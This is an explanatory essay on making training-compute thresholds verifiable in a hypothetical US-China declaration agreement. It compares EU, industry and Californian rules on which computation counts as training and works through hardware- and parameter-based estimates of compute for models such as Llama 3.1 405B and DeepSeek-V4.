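# Defining Training Compute and Reportable AI Development Events So That They Can Be Verified

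## What a verifiable definition must do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in making an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to choose which models to scrutinize, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. Writers on arms control now ask whether rival states could also use it to keep each other informed about their AI development. Such an arrangement would need a shared definition, because if two governments count operations differently, each can in good faith accuse the other of a violation, and an inspection will not settle the dispute.

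The example used from here on is an agreement between two states to declare in advance any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a version of this duty for the United States and China as a "deliberately demanding reference case". That version prohibits any run above a specified quantity of computation on covered chips unless the state declares the run and accepts monitoring. Daley named no quantity, so 10^26 is only an illustration.

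Under this modest bargain, both states would keep developing AI, and each would get warning of the other's largest projects. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing sites to keep tamper-resistant records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips. Daley assumes that both sides want the warning. A state that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign, however good the definition.

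### Chips, training runs and two units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. AI chips are processors that can do huge numbers of the required multiplications and additions at the same time. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, connected by a fast network into a cluster so that they can work on one job.

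Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training refines the result, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples) or reinforcement learning (adjusting the model according to scores for its attempts at a task). Inference uses a trained model to produce answers and does not change its parameters. One cluster can do all of this work, so a foreign government that knows only that a cluster is busy cannot tell whether anyone is training a model there.

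FLOP is an amount of computation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and it becomes an amount only over time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

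At peak speed, A100s would need about 530,000 chip-weeks to reach the reference case's threshold. A cluster of 10,000 would take about a year, and a cluster of 100,000 a little over five weeks. Both would take longer in practice because training never keeps chips at their peak speed.

FLOP/s measures a cluster's computing capacity, and FLOP measures the total computation used in a training run. A state that counts 100,000 A100s in a rival's cluster can work out the cluster's capacity and the earliest date a training run there could pass 10^26 FLOP, but it can't tell from the count whether such a run has taken place. A rule on capacity would cover the cluster from the day it opened, even if it were used only for inference.

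### Fixing a term by its measurement

An operational definition ties a term to the procedure used to measure it. A hospital, for example, can make "fever" precise by defining it as a reading above 38 °C on a particular kind of thermometer, at a particular place on the body. Nurses who disagree about whether a patient has a fever can then check by taking the temperature again.

"A large training run" is not an operational term, and "a run above 10^26 FLOP" becomes one only with an agreed method for measuring compute. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that no standard method existed. They recommended one and added that its exact details were not critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a disagreement by a factor of two amounts to six months of progress. That is acceptable for a regulator that wants a rough filter and will see the next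 model anyway. A treaty between rivals needs a tighter definition, because those six months may be most of the warning's value and an accusation of cheating is most likely to concern a run close to the threshold.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, treat the conversion of policy goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task that comes before the choice of verification method. For the reference case, the conversion requires six things:

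- an inclusion rule, which settles what computation counts towards the total
- a unit
- an estimation method with a stated margin of error
- a threshold
- a trigger date, on which the duty to declare begins
- evidence that another party can examine

A compute threshold is not enough without a rule for which phases of training count towards it. Suppose that a laboratory pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and then spends a further 14 per cent of that amount on fine-tuning. (Heim and Koessler put the usual share at around 1 per cent; 14 per cent was the highest they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.) The total, 1.026 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the threshold, so the laboratory must declare the run if the rule counts both phases but not if it counts only pre-training.

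The choice of unit can also cause problems. Heim and Koessler use "operations" of any type, since training could one day move from floating-point to integer arithmetic. If a treaty counted only floating-point operations, an integer training run would, if the treaty were read literally, have zero compute.

A verifiable definition must also account for the margin of error. The invented run is 2.6 per cent over the threshold, so if the agreed method is accurate only to within 10 per cent, neither government can tell whether the run crossed it. The parties could require a declaration whenever the upper end of the estimate passes 10^26 FLOP, which in this example would catch every run with a central estimate above roughly 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. They could also give the developer the benefit of the doubt. Either rule works if they agree on it before the first disputed run.

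Where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement, because one high enough to exclude the many harmless models would also miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute.

"In advance" must also be tied to a specific date. The laboratory may have planned for 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start and decided on the heavy fine-tuning three months later. If the declaration was due by the start of pre-training, the deadline passed before anyone knew there was something to declare.

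Evidence, the last item in the list, limits all the other choices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The Board adds that developers' own reports do not replace outside oversight. For example, an inclusion rule that depends on what an engineer intended might be clear to the engineer but leave the other state nothing to check.

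### Accuracy and completeness

If one of the two states declares three training runs, with a figure for each, the other state has two separate claims to verify: that the declaration is accurate, meaning the three figures are true, and that it is complete, meaning there was no fourth run.

Accuracy is easier to verify than completeness because the checking can start from a known laboratory, cluster and dates, while a search for undeclared activity has no such starting point. Daley recalls that the 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a secret test might go unnoticed. Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any seismic measurement, and the treaty signed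 later that year did not ban underground tests.

The parties to a compute agreement would face the same kind of choice. Daley lists what they would have to settle: how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. A definition in terms of computation helps here because it links a hidden run to a minimum quantity of hardware. If inspectors can account for all but 5,000 of a state's A100s, and the state has no other suitable chips, the missing ones would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips would take less time, but the same reasoning applies. Accounting for chips is difficult, but it replaces the hopeless task of proving that no secret run exists anywhere.

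Completeness also depends on the wording of the rule. If two firms in different countries share the training of one model, each may perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP and log it accurately. Whether a declaration is missing then depends on whether the agreement counts computation by model or by firm, since neither firm owes one if it counts by firm. Daley therefore treats a clandestine cluster as a problem of detection, and a run divided among firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution that better satellites would do little to solve.

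### Why training compute

If developers must declare a training run in advance, the definition cannot rely on most measures other than training compute. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist, and the number of its users becomes known only after release. Training compute can be estimated from the planned design of the model and the amount of data. Developers have their own reasons to make that estimate carefully, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip time for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a rental price they called rather optimistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that relies on such estimates. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training, and the companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access.

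Computation also has a physical side that data and algorithms lack. People can copy a dataset or an idea with almost no effort, but a large run needs chips, electricity and cooling, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. The chips also come from few suppliers. According to the Board, TSMC alone manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design, which matters to firms that guard both. Evasion is still possible. The Board points out that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and an agreement between two states would be vulnerable to this.

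The remaining reason is the link between training compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it while keeping the same algorithms ends up with a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate. Their argument applies to developers who change the run to escape the rule, but not to those who leave the run alone and report a smaller number.

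Even so, states count training compute only as a proxy for risk, which they cannot measure directly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Every link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, could therefore perform like a model pre-trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP but without post-training. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run by computing for longer on each question at inference.

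How much this matters depends partly on how fast the link weakens. Heim and Koessler, responding in 2024 to the objection that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete, expected a gradual change. Two years later, Daley defends training compute for the near term but says it is not a permanent proxy. What a state does with the number matters even more. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. The reference case also uses the threshold only as a first filter, so the developer of a harmless run above 10^26 FLOP has to file a declaration and accept some monitoring. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because both states can comply fully and still be surprised.

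### Duties in force in December 2026

Some domestic law already ties reporting to training compute. The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. No agreement between states reported by early December 2026 appears to contain a compute threshold. China and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November their leaders reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The San Francisco Declaration, which ten states signed the same month, concerns supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). International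 limits on the scale of training exist only as proposals, such as the plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China.

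## Which computation counts as training

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", but the article that sets the threshold does not list what belongs in the total. According to Recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data are training examples that an AI model produced.) The recital does not specify whether other items, such as failed experiments, count.

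### Four inclusion rules

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns the recital into a working rule. Developers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. They may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
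- purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations
- research that helps the model only through lessons that people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a new "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher"
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
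- repeating calculations to save memory

The same annex contains a narrower count, limited to computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", so a model can have two different totals under the same guidelines. The narrower count applies to models below the systemic-risk level, for which the Commission uses a much lower figure of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

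The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do guide enforcement, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's page still offered the 2025 text of the guidelines in August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for them, but the contents it describes match the 2025 text.

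Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a different rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the similarly titled 2024 paper with Koessler.) A computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second condition is meant to catch training material that would be of little use for any other model. To limit paperwork, developers would not have to track minor items in detail if these came to less than 20 per cent of the total, although a regulator could still ask for any of them.

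In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, leaves repeated calculations and discarded versions of a model out of the total. It treats a combination of models as one model only if the developer has trained the parts together, at least partially, and it accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. The brief does not mention synthetic data, distillation or the generation of material for reinforcement learning.

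California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model (a general model that can serve many uses). Under that wording, a laboratory whose fine-tuning took the total past 10^26 operations would have to count both the original training and the fine-tuning. The wording does not settle which computation belongs to a "training run".

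The table applies the four rules to six hard cases. A rollout is one of a model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. Merging means combining the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them.

| Case | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, with rejected samples, unless the data is public | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | Not addressed | Not addressed |
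| Distillation | Teacher's training does not count; its work on the student's data appears to | Teacher's training does not count; its work on the student's data does | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Rollouts | Count under the general rule | Count | Not addressed | Reinforcement learning counts; rollouts not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count | Not addressed |
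| Merged models | Add the parts | Add the parts, with any shared base counted once | Add the parts if trained together afterwards | Unclear |
| Ten 10^25 models in one | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 if trained together afterwards, otherwise ten separate figures | Unclear |

### Rollouts and self-play

The two ways of counting differ most for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network picked out promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search then explored how the game might continue and found better moves. The network trained on those moves, which made it a better guide for the next search.

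Erben and colleagues put the cost of the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the cost of training on that move at about 10^11. The ratio is

5.4 × 10^13 ÷ 10^11 = 540.

Counting both gives 5.41 × 10^13 FLOP per move, of which self-play accounts for 99.8 per cent. A developer who left out the same share of a 10^26 FLOP run would declare about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold.

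Erben and colleagues include self-play because the positions depend on the state of the network at that moment and would lose much of their value for training another network. They describe the search as "directly contributing" to parameter updates, the same phrase the Commission uses for its narrower count. An engineer could just as reasonably read the phrase as covering only the arithmetic that changes the parameters. Counts could differ 540-fold under a treaty that relied on this phrase alone, so the treaty should name rollouts and self-play explicitly.

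Go is an extreme case because each move required a long search. For a language model, generating a token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes roughly six. If a developer trains on every token of every rollout, leaving out generation reduces the count from eight operations to six, or by a quarter. If the developer generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on, generation takes twenty operations for every six of training, and leaving it out reduces the count by 77 per cent.

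How much this matters for a whole model depends on the share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning, and there is little published evidence on that. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, they cite a 2025 estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the total, a share they say they probably would not have expected a year earlier. Of the developers of reasoning models they considered, only DeepSeek had published details of how it divided its compute.

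If 20 per cent of training compute is used outside pre-training, as estimated for R1, a rule that counts only pre-training would miss models that used between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in that phase. This estimate covers only one model, so negotiators can't treat 20 per cent as an upper limit, and they would be wise to choose a rule that still works if the share grows.

Including rollouts makes the count harder to check in one respect, because generating them is inference, which a developer can run on different chips from those that update the parameters, or even in a different building. Monitors who watched only the training cluster would miss most of the computation in a case like AlphaGo Zero, so the records would have to cover any inference whose outputs are used in training.

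A broad rule is easier to check with a hardware-based estimate, which is calculated from the chips used and how long they ran. Such an estimate includes everything the developer's chips did, whatever the technique, and Erben and colleagues point out that it cannot separate the operations a definition includes from those it leaves out. Each exclusion therefore widens the gap between the declared figure and the figure that chip records support, and the inspector has to rely on the developer's account of what the remaining computation was for.

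### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data is much the same work as generating rollouts. The European Commission counts the compute used for it if the data is not public, including compute spent on samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 belongs in the total, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten.

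The effect can decide whether a run crosses the threshold. Suppose that a laboratory spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training, of which 1.5 × 10^25 goes on synthetic data. A model of the same size generated that data, the laboratory kept one sample in ten, and it trained on each sample once. Generation then cost twenty operations for every six of training:

1.5 × 10^25 × 20/6 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total is 1.4 × 10^26 under the Commission's rule, well above the reference case's threshold, but it remains 9 × 10^25 under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, so the laboratory does not have to report anything.

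Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, mainly because a dataset remains useful after the training run. Its owner can store it, sell it or use it for entirely different models, much like a collection of human writing. They also doubt that anyone could measure this compute. An auditor will find it difficult to tell which examples in a dataset are synthetic, let alone which model produced them. The compute per example also varies with how many examples the developer rejects. Ultrafeedback, a dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, and many of their developers had not disclosed how much compute they used. Finally, Erben and colleagues do not want the rule to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it.

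These are serious practical objections, but they conflict with the law. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation by name, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it should count under this wording. The Commission's interpretation is the better reading of the Act as it stands. Negotiators of a new treaty could choose either approach.

A developer could exploit the boundaries of both rules. Erben and colleagues count self-play because it depends on the current model, but in a worked example they classify a model's stored answers to a set of prompts as reusable data, even when the model in training wrote them itself. A laboratory could therefore stop training at intervals, have the latest version attempt thousands of tasks, save the best answers as a dataset and continue training. The model would learn from its own attempts, much as it does in reinforcement learning, but the compute used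 to generate them would not be counted.

Under the Commission's exemption for public data, a developer could publish its synthetic dataset and exclude the compute used to generate it from the total, even though publishing doesn't change how much compute was used. Publishing would help competitors, which discourages this, but a government might accept that to keep a large run below a treaty threshold. The treatment of rejected samples is also awkward, because a developer that keeps ten of 100 samples must count the compute for all 100, while one that rejects the whole batch as a failed experiment counts none of it.

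For the reference case, a simpler rule would count all data generation that a developer does for a model on chips it owns or rents, whether or not it publishes the data. The developer could list purchased data separately, without a FLOP figure. This rule would favor companies that buy data, as Erben and colleagues fear, but it would limit the count to computation on hardware that an inspector can find. The rule would have to treat affiliated companies as one, because otherwise a developer could avoid the count by moving data generation to a subsidiary.

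### Teachers and other helper models

For distillation, both the European Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to train the teacher. A student trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore learn from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and stay below the reference case's threshold. This omission matters little if the same state declared the teacher, because its rival already knows about the larger project. If the teacher came from a third country outside the agreement, the rival could tell little about it from the student's declared figure.

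During distillation, the teacher may label each piece of training text with soft labels, which are probabilities for all the possible next tokens instead of a single right answer. Producing them takes about two operations per teacher parameter for each token. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, this is about twenty operations per student parameter, compared with six for training the student on the same token. Counting the teacher's computation as training would therefore make the total more than four times as large.

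Erben and colleagues include this work, but their two questions don't clearly support including it. A frozen teacher that labels a fixed body of text doesn't respond to the student's current state, and the developer could save the labels for another student. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the unresolved problems of their framework. The Commission's list of exclusions covers the parent model's training but not its later work, so the Commission's general rule appears to include that later work. A developer that buys access to a closed model over the internet will often be unable to comply with this rule because it doesn't know the model's size or what hardware it runs on.

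The rules also differ on models that learn alongside the main one. In a generative adversarial network, one model learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models and gives reward models and value functions (which predict how well an attempt is likely to turn out) as examples. Some reinforcement-learning methods train a value function alongside the main model throughout the run, so the two rules could give different totals for the same run.

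Many techniques of this kind use too little compute for the choice to affect the total. Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, is a well-documented example. After the original training and some fine-tuning, its developers improved it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They collected answers from the model itself and from a pool of outside models, used another capable model to grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. They then used the reference model, which is the model as it was before this phase, to compute the probability of each answer. During training, they compared those probabilities with the current model's and adjusted its parameters.

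Erben and colleagues exclude the answers and grades, which other developers could reuse. They include the reference model's probabilities, because these are of no use for training a different model, and the training itself. With 405 billion parameters, about 150 million tokens and eight operations per parameter and token (six for training and two for the reference model), the cost is

8 × 150 × 10^6 × 405 × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

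The original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much as the preference tuning, so leaving the tuning out would not change any declared figure. Yet the tuning raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, and Erben and colleagues warn that low-compute methods like this can significantly improve particular capabilities that matter for safety. No rule about which computation to count can make the declared figure reflect such gains, because the tuning uses so little compute.

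The 20 per cent allowance exists because demanding full records for such small items would waste effort. Erben and colleagues set it slightly above the disagreement that remained after they averaged two methods of estimating compute. They argue that errors of this size hardly matter when thresholds differ by factors of ten. Such errors would matter, however, in a dispute over a fixed limit. If the untracked items are also left out of the total, a run of almost 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP can be reported as 10^26. A reinforcement-learning phase only slightly smaller than DeepSeek-R1's could go entirely untracked. The Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent allowance is a better starting point for a treaty, and the parties could limit it to minor operations so that no whole phase of training is exempt.

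### Discarded runs

The European Commission, Erben and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum all exclude experiments whose results do not go into the final model. Developers try many designs before a large run, and what they learn may help every model they build afterwards. Adding all of that research to one model's total would make the total a poor guide to that model's capabilities. It would also be hard to decide which model to count the research toward.

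An outside observer cannot see which computation contributed to the final model. Suppose a laboratory uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run, abandons it and starts again from scratch, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Its chips have performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the final model's training compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To accept the lower figure, an inspector needs evidence that the second run used nothing from the first, including parameters and training data. If the laboratory had resumed from a saved copy of the first model, the computation used to produce that copy would also count.

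The Commission's exclusion for lessons that people learn is sensible as a description of research, but it depends on what the researchers were thinking. A treaty could instead require developers to record where each run's starting parameters and data came from. Developers could exclude a discarded run only if those records showed no connection to the final model, and any run with missing records would count.

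Erben and colleagues define their count in terms of "the final deployed model", which suits a law about products on the market but makes it difficult to require declarations in advance. When a run starts, nobody knows whether the developer will keep the result, and a government may use a model internally without ever releasing it. Daley's reference case avoids this problem by applying to runs. A single run above 10^26 FLOP requires a declaration even if the developer later discards the model, and the exclusion of discarded work matters only when someone adds several smaller runs together.

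### Merged models and ten models in one

A merged model has one set of parameters but several training histories. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and makes two copies. It trains one further on computer code and the other on biology, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP for each, and then averages their parameters. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add both specialisations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the full training compute of each copy would count the base twice and give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

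The European Commission requires developers to include the compute that trained the combined parameters. It does not discuss a shared base, but the natural reading is also to count the base's compute once, since the laboratory performed that computation only once. How the Frontier Model Forum's brief applies is less clear. If the laboratory trains the merged model a little further, all the compute counts toward one model. If it stops after averaging, it has not trained the parts together, and it might argue that it has only two models of 9 × 10^25, both below the threshold.

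Erben and colleagues count a merged model's training compute as the sum of the compute used to train its parts. They admit that this sum overstates what merging achieves, because the combined model gains less than the extra computation would suggest, but they accept the overstatement. They also add the parts together when a developer fuses separately trained models for text and images.

They take the opposite view of a model assembled from ten others. In their example, a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some specialised parts of the network process any given input. They recommend counting only the largest part, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because the combined model uses abilities its parts already have and does not necessarily create new ones. They recognise that developers could hide computation by joining one large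 model to many slightly smaller ones. They found no evidence that this would become common, and suggest that regulators reconsider if it does.

The Commission's rule gives a figure ten times as high, because it includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. The sum is exactly 10^26, so any joint training puts the model above the threshold. The Forum would reach the same total once that joint training was done.

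Adding the parts is the safer choice for the reference case. If only the largest part counted, a state could divide a project of 10^26 FLOP into ten runs, declare none of them and combine the results without breaking the agreement. The count would also depend on how the models were combined, since averaging two models would add their compute but using them as experts would not. An inspector cannot determine the method from satellite images or power records. With addition, an inspector could total the logs of ten known runs, given reliable records of which models went into the final one.

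Some loopholes would remain. A developer can keep the ten models separate and use software to send each question to the most suitable one. Neither Erben and colleagues nor the Forum would add up the models' compute, because no new model results, although users might notice little difference from a combined model. A developer might also decide to combine its models only after training them all. It would then have owed no declaration when any of the ten runs began.

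## How training compute is estimated, and with what error

Even when two governments agree on which computation counts, developers have to estimate the total rather than measure it directly. They can base the estimate on the hardware they used (chips, speed and time) or on the model they trained (parameters and data). The two methods need different information and have different sources of error.

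The main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024. It is far behind today's best models, but the inputs for both methods are public, which is rare for a model of its size.

### Counting from the hardware

A hardware-based estimate starts from the most that the chips could have done. It then scales this down by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the workload achieved:

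training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells developers to apply the formula to each period and add the results. Only the product of chips and time matters, so a figure for total chip hours is enough.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how much AI progress depends on computing power, gives 30.84 million chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100. That equals 16,384 chips running for about 78 days. The H100's peak speed in a 16-bit number format is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have performed

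30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each chip achieved between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the stage of pre-training, or 38 to 43 per cent of its peak rate. At 400 trillion, the rate when 16,384 chips worked on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, the estimate of training compute is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

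Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. The Frontier Model Forum leaves utilisation out when it describes the hardware method, and simply multiplies chip-days by peak speed. Calculated that way, Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the reference case's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although it used less than half of that. The result is a poor estimate of the compute used, but a useful upper limit, since no run on those chips can exceed it.

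Utilisation also needs a definition. Meta reports model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations the model needs per token, multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer calculates the operations per token from the model's architecture and then puts the resulting utilisation into the hardware formula, peak speed and time cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate again. The hardware-based estimate is a separate measurement only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters inside the chips.

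Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is doing any work. A chip can be busy all the time while running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, and a developer who used the software's figure for that chip would report two and a half times the actual compute. The Commission's formula requires the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip) but does not define utilisation.

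The assumed utilisation can decide a model's legal status. For one unnamed image model, the Commission multiplied 200,000 chip hours by a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and assumed 50 per cent utilisation. This gave 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold that helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. At 40 per cent utilisation, about what Meta achieved, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

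### Where the six comes from

An architecture-based estimate needs no information about chips. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large grids of parameters. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter in a matrix by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter takes two operations. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, counts Llama 3's operations this way for each matrix. One type of matrix in Llama 3.1 405B measures 16,384 by 53,248, or about 872 million parameters, so it takes about 1.7 billion operations per token.

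This first step is the forward pass, and it ends with a prediction of the next token. In training, a backward pass follows. The software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change. At each matrix it makes two calculations. One finds how the error depends on the numbers that entered the matrix, which the software needs in order to continue to the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. Each takes as many operations as the forward pass, as *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on backing up models during training, explains. The total per parameter and token is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so

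training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta published the same figure. The formula ignores smaller steps such as normalisation, which Erben and colleagues consider negligible. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation.

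The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek (2026) describes such a model in *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an estimate of 3.2 × 10^26, which is 33 times as high. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

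The correct figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, partly through reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model. If the parts of this work that count under the Act added slightly more than 3 per cent to the pre-training figure, the model would be over the threshold.

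### When six is the wrong number

The formula covers only work that involves parameters. Language models also use attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it, so longer texts require more work per token. In *LIMINAL*'s count, two terms for each layer grow with the length of the text. Together they come to 4 × width operations for each earlier token, where the width is the number of values that represent a token (16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B). On average a token has half the sequence behind it, so attention costs about 2 × length × width per layer. A layer of a standard model has about 12 × width² parameters, which take 24 × width² operations in the forward pass. Attention therefore adds the fraction

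(2 × length × width) ÷ (24 × width²) = length ÷ (12 × width).

Including the backward pass triples both quantities, so the fraction stays the same. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 4 per cent at 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent at 131,072. Erben and colleagues say that about 5 per cent of the model's training used the longer sequences. With that weighting, attention adds about 7 per cent and brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the 4.06 × 10^25 from their detailed count. They consider the simple formula good enough for most runs, but not for training mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens.

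The Commission's guidelines appear to contain a slip. They limit the simple formula to "large" models, which they define as those with far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. By the derivation above, the model's width must be far larger than that figure, not its parameter count. For a context of 131,072 tokens, the figure is about 10,900. Llama's 405 billion parameters easily pass the Commission's test, although attention would add two-thirds to the count. Its width is only one and a half times 10,900, so a test based on width would correctly rule out the formula.

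A detailed count also depends on conventions. Some software also compares each token with later tokens and discards the results. Counting those comparisons would double the compute counted for attention and raise Llama's total to about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. *Checkmate*'s own detailed count, which covers all three phases of pre-training, is only 3.49 × 10^25. The paper presents this as a close match to a published budget of 3.5 × 10^25, but the budget in Meta's report is 3.8 × 10^25. Two detailed counts of the same well-documented model differ by 16 per cent.

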